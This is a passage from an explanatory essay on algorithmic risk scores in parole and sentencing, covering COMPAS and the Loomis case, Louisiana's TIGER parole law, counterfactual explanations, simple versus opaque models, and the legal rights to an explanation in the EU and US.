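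He lost. Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12). He could also argue that other information showed the score to be wrong. But she set limits. A score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision. Each report that contains one must also warn the judge that:

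- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors
- nobody has yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin
- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but added that a judge who considers a risk score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

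The ruling lets a defendant check the facts but gives him little help in working out whether they matter. If the form had listed 12 arrests when Loomis had only 11, he could have corrected it and still not known whether the correction would change anything. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether the tool was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but nobody can repeat the sentencing without it, and the experiments on stockings and faces are a reason not to rely on his own account.

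### Two ways to be fair

In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis, replying that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

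Both claims can be true. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people each, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. In the first group, 50 people have a high score, and 20 of them don't reoffend. Neither do 40 of the 50 people with a low score, so a third of the 60 people who don't reoffend had a high score. In the second group, only 25 people have a high score, and the same calculation gives 10 out of 70, or 14%. The score means the same thing in each group, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high score if they are in the first.

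Mathematicians soon proved that this conflict is unavoidable when groups reoffend at different recorded rates and predictions are imperfect. It would arise with a published formula or a secret one, so a prisoner who wants to argue about it needs statistics on other people, which an explanation of his own score won't contain.

### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana, unlike Wisconsin, allows a score alone to decide a case. The state rates its prisoners with TIGER, which its corrections department developed with researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU). TIGER was originally meant to help plan support for prisoners. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that funded some of the work, described a project in 2017 that would pair TIGER with an individual plan for each prisoner's return to society. The project was aimed at people with a moderate to high risk of reoffending, who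 now can't get parole because of their scores.

The change came with a state law that took effect in August 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions for parole. A prisoner must have had no major disciplinary offence for three years, completed 100 hours of preparation for release where the prison offers it, finished any drug treatment he needs, completed a course such as literacy or job training, and obtained a low-risk rating from an approved tool. The Louisiana Legislature's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) already required the low-risk rating for some prisoners.

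Eligibility depends on the TIGER score and four other conditions, so ProPublica, which investigated the law with Verite News in 2025, went too far in calling TIGER the sole measure. But a prisoner must meet every condition, so passing every available course cannot make up for a moderate score.

He can't easily lower the score either, because most of the inputs that ProPublica identified are facts about his past: the crimes he committed, his work history, his age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions, and any earlier parole revocations. None of these reflects what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself.

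Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, and had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote that TIGER rated him a moderate risk and he was no longer eligible. Decades earlier he had broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and parole violations weigh heavily in the score. Alexander can't read or write, so he dictated his answers to ProPublica's questions. He said prisoners had no idea how the scores worked, and that officials had told him he could do nothing to change his.

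So he knew which rule had stopped him and roughly which facts lay behind it, but nobody with the power to hear his objection was available to him. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, did get a hearing before the board. When a member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, Allen said that it was. His warden praised his work, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. His case shows that a hearing can bring in information that the score's inputs leave out. It doesn't prove that the score was wrong, since many people with a moderate risk never reoffend.

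### What happened after the law changed

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the board had paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to 26%.

If the board had kept granting parole at the old rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people. The smaller number of hearings accounts for about 515 of the 673 fewer releases, and the lower grant rate for the other 158. But the score is only one reason there were fewer hearings. The law also tripled the length of the clean disciplinary record that prisoners need, and the board's director points out that an earlier reform had already released many of those who were eligible. ProPublica counted at least 70 hearings that the board cancelled between August and mid-December 2024 because of a risk score.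 That count leaves out prisoners who saw their scores and never applied.

Later changes have not removed the barrier for most prisoners. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) created a separate route to parole that doesn't require a risk score, for people the federal government wants to deport. ProPublica reported that the board didn't have to apply the low-risk requirement at hearings that August. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, May 2026) still described the parole board as having largely lost its power to an algorithm.

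A prisoner who gets past the score may still not get a good explanation. Ray Soileau was in prison for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother and the assistant police chief both supported his release, and four of the five board members voted to free him. The fifth voted no, telling him that his mother did need him, but that she didn't need "that kind of help". He could understand the reason and see the person who gave it, but that one vote blocked his release and made him wait five years to apply again.

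Alabama's arrangement is almost the opposite of Louisiana's. Holmes (2026), in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*, reports an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union in which a low-risk rating made little difference, while opposition at the hearing sharply reduced the chance of release. Applicants there are not allowed to speak for themselves. A prisoner with a low-risk rating may be no better able to dispute a refusal than Calvin Alexander was.

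### Does any parole board use a deep network?

No parole board is publicly known to use a deep neural network. The COMPAS risk score is a weighted sum, according to its published outline. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) doesn't give TIGER's formula, but one of its researchers said that new versions then in development used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. In England and Wales, the official reconviction score also comes from logistic regression, based mostly on age, sex and criminal record.

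The most complex documented case is in Pennsylvania, where the statistician Richard Berk built forecasts for the parole board with a *random forest*, a method that trains hundreds of decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. A random forest is probably opaque to a person inspecting it, by Søgaard's test of size. It is not a neural network, though, and the board used the forecasts as advice.

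It is impossible to be sure whether any parole board uses a deep network, because a company could sell one without saying so. But there would be little reason to use one, since deep networks do best on raw data such as images, sound and text, and a prisoner's file usually reaches the tool as a short list of facts.

### One conviction fewer

The prisoner could get some of what he needs from a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that people affected by automated decisions should receive such explanations, partly because an investigator can produce them by running the system again with different inputs, without examining its internal workings.

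In the toy risk network, if the 25-year-old man had three convictions instead of four, his score would be 0.3 instead of 0.7, well below the board's limit. The board could tell him, "With one conviction fewer, you would have been released." This is exactly true of the network, and it would be useful if one of the convictions belonged to somebody else, because he would know that the error had kept him in prison. Rodríguez needed this kind of explanation, and Northpointe could have provided it by running his form again with the answer corrected, without publishing any weights.

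If all four convictions are his, the explanation is less helpful, because he can't undo one. It is equally true that he would have been released if he had been 30, and from this he can at least learn that the network's answer will change if he waits and stays out of trouble. A board that gives only one explanation can choose the one that raises the fewest questions. Neither explanation covers the second unit, which lowers the score for people over forty, or why the standard is one conviction per decade of life.

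The most serious omission is how the convictions came about. Suppose that two men of 25 have each committed eight offences. Police patrol the first man's district constantly, and half of all offences there end in a conviction. In the second man's district, only a quarter do. The first man has four convictions and scores 0.7. The second has two, which is fewer than his 2.5 decades of life, so the first unit outputs zero and he scores 0.1. Only the first man stays in prison, although both committed the same number of offences.

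If most people in the first district are black and most in the second are white, convictions act as a *proxy* for race, an input that carries information about it. The network never receives anyone's race, so an investigator who asked what would happen if the first man were white would find no input to change, and might wrongly conclude that race had no effect.

Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, made the same objection to the real score when she spoke to ProPublica. Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, she said, but the police arrest black people more often because they patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily. She also objected to counting work history, because people who grow up in poor areas have fewer job opportunities. A tool that does so "suggests that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier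 people".

Testing the network's accuracy may not expose the problem. Developers usually count someone as a reoffender if the police arrest him again or a court sends him back to prison. The heavily policed man is more likely to be arrested or imprisoned again even if he behaves exactly like the other man, so the network would look right about both. Someone has to question the records themselves to find the fault.

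### The case for replacing the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for decisions like these people should use simple models instead of explaining opaque ones.

Her first concern is whether an explanation is faithful to the model it explains. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two always agreed, nobody would need the original. If they agree 90% of the time, one prisoner in ten may get an explanation that doesn't fit his case, with no way of knowing it. A simple model avoids this problem because it can itself serve as the explanation.

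Her second claim is that complex methods rarely do much better than simple ones on data made up of meaningful facts, such as ages and prior offences, once researchers have prepared the data well. She also has a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

Recidivism is her best example. Rudin and her colleagues developed a method called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, and applied it to the Broward County data. One list predicts an arrest within two years if:

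1. the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or
2. the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
3. the person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. If we count the prisoner's convictions as prior offences, the third rule applies to him. With one fewer conviction, none of them would. He could work this out himself from a posted copy of the rules.

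Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made a similar comparison in 2018, using records of about 7,000 defendants from the same county.

| Method | Facts used | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Up to 137 answers | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | Seven | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| A more flexible, nonlinear method | Seven | 65.2% |

The best result in the table uses the same two facts as the toy network. Dressel and Farid also gave short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants to people they recruited online, who had no training in criminal justice. A majority vote among 20 of these people was right 67% of the time.

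This is strong evidence that nobody has to accept an opaque model to predict reoffending from a short list of facts. It doesn't show that the simple models are good, since all of them are wrong about one person in three, perhaps because the facts on file don't determine what someone will do after release. A simple rule can also be as unfair as a complicated one, and the list of prior offences contains the same proxies. But everyone can see the simple rule, so a prisoner or his lawyer could ask why Florida should hold being a 19-year-old man against anybody.

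Rudin's proposal also can't overcome secrecy or a legislature's choices. COMPAS may already be fairly simple, but it is secret, and a published version of TIGER would have kept Calvin Alexander in prison for the same reasons.

### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers deny that a decision-making system has to be understandable. Alex John London argued in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that medicine has never met this requirement. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, and patients have suffered when doctors trusted those theories over results. On his view, careful testing justifies a treatment by showing that it works for a particular purpose in a particular kind of patient. He would require the same testing of an opaque diagnostic system.

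Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the demand for interpretability is unclear, and that people make it because they want something else, such as a justified decision or protection from discrimination. They can often get those things in other ways. To find out whether a system discriminates, for example, an investigator can compare its outputs for different groups and examine the data it learned from.

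Much of this applies to parole. In the toy case, the problem with the heavily policed district is in the records, and studying the network's weights would not reveal it. Krishnan is also right that a prisoner can check the facts used about him and learn which different facts would have changed the decision, without anyone understanding the network's mechanism.

But London's argument requires proof that a system is reliable for the purpose it is used for, and parole tools have trouble meeting that condition. LSU reports that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool the state used before, and that its developers drew on 15 years of outcomes for more than 100,000 released prisoners. If the figure is right, it is a large improvement. About 42% of people released in Louisiana returned to prison within five years, so someone who predicted that nobody would return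 would be right 58% of the time. However, the 80% figure comes from the developers, and it measures how well the tool predicts. The state would need different evidence to show that refusing a hearing to everyone above a certain score makes the public safer.

The rule also makes that evidence harder to collect. Now that only low-risk prisoners can get parole, the state will stop learning how people with moderate scores do under supervision.

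Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER may correctly predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend, but can't identify which 40. If the state refuses parole to all 100, the prediction can be reliable for the group while 60 people who would not have reoffended stay in prison. A patient can accept a treatment that helps most people because she is likely to benefit and is free to decline it. The prisoner didn't agree to the risk of being one of the 60, and the tool's reliability doesn't help him argue that he is.

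### A network that explained the judges

Deep networks have helped to explain human decisions about detention. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a person stays in jail after an arrest. They trained a deep network to predict those decisions using only the pixels of the police photograph.

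The face mattered a great deal. Judges jailed defendants in the quarter with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the lowest quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and for non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the variation the researchers could predict with all their data. Race, skin tone and traits that psychologists already study, such as how trustworthy a face looks, explained only part of this.

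At that point the researchers had an accurate prediction but did not know what the network was responding to. They trained a second network to generate realistic faces, and altered each face gradually until the first network's prediction rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these images, which differed only in ways that mattered to the prediction, and asked them to describe the difference. Many said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then repeated the procedure while holding grooming fixed, and people noticed that some faces were fuller, or heavier. Other people rated real photographs for both traits. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces.

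Neither hypothesis had appeared in earlier research, and people who worked in the courts didn't seem to know about either. This is good evidence that a network's features need not be alien, since people could describe two of them in ordinary words. The method is also close to a counterfactual explanation, since it alters an input until the output changes, but people still have to work out what changed in the input.

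The two traits leave much of the network's prediction unexplained. The results are also correlations, and a defendant who looks unkempt in a photograph may differ in other ways that the judge noticed in person but the records omit. Still, the experiment is a reason to worry about training a parole network on the decisions of experienced judges. If the network saw photographs, it could learn to favour the well groomed, and its designers would have no reason to test for that unless someone had already described the habit.

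### What the law entitles him to

European law gives the clearest right to an explanation, though mainly to people refused credit. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German company. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it, and so fell under the strict limits in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). By the same reasoning, an agency couldn't avoid responsibility for a risk score by having an official sign the refusal of parole.

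In February 2025 the court explained what such a person may ask for. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be, telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

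A prisoner in Europe can't simply rely on these rulings, because a separate directive covers data that authorities use to carry out criminal penalties. It restricts fully automated decisions and requires at least a right to human intervention, but its provision on access lacks the GDPR's wording about the logic involved.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may help him more. If a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system has legal effects for him, and he believes the decision harms his health, safety or fundamental rights, he may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. A points score that officials devised entirely by hand would probably not count as AI, so he might have a weaker claim to an explanation of a simple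 tool than of a complicated one.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the date is now less clear. The EU's Digital Omnibus came into force in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as assessing the risk of reoffending, and to August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and a prisoner would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

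The United States has no general equivalent. The Constitution forbids a state to take away someone's liberty without due process, but the Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz v. Inmates* (1979) that a prisoner has no constitutional right to parole. If state law creates a real expectation of release, the prisoner is entitled to a chance to be heard and a statement of why the board refused parole. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), the court confirmed that federal judges may not review whether those reasons were good.

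A prisoner in Louisiana may not get even that. Federal courts have generally found that the state's law leaves parole to the board's discretion and so creates no such expectation. He has no right to appeal a refusal. The protections in Loomis don't apply to him either, because they come from another state and concern sentencing, where defendants have stronger rights. Bradley wrote that a sentence decided by a COMPAS score would raise due process problems, since a defendant is entitled to a sentence based on his own case and not on group data.

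The more promising challenge to TIGER rests on the Constitution's ban on laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the 2024 law appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been treated as part of a sentence and a prisoner can't improve his score through good behaviour. If a court agreed, Calvin Alexander could get his hearing back without the state explaining how it had calculated his risk.
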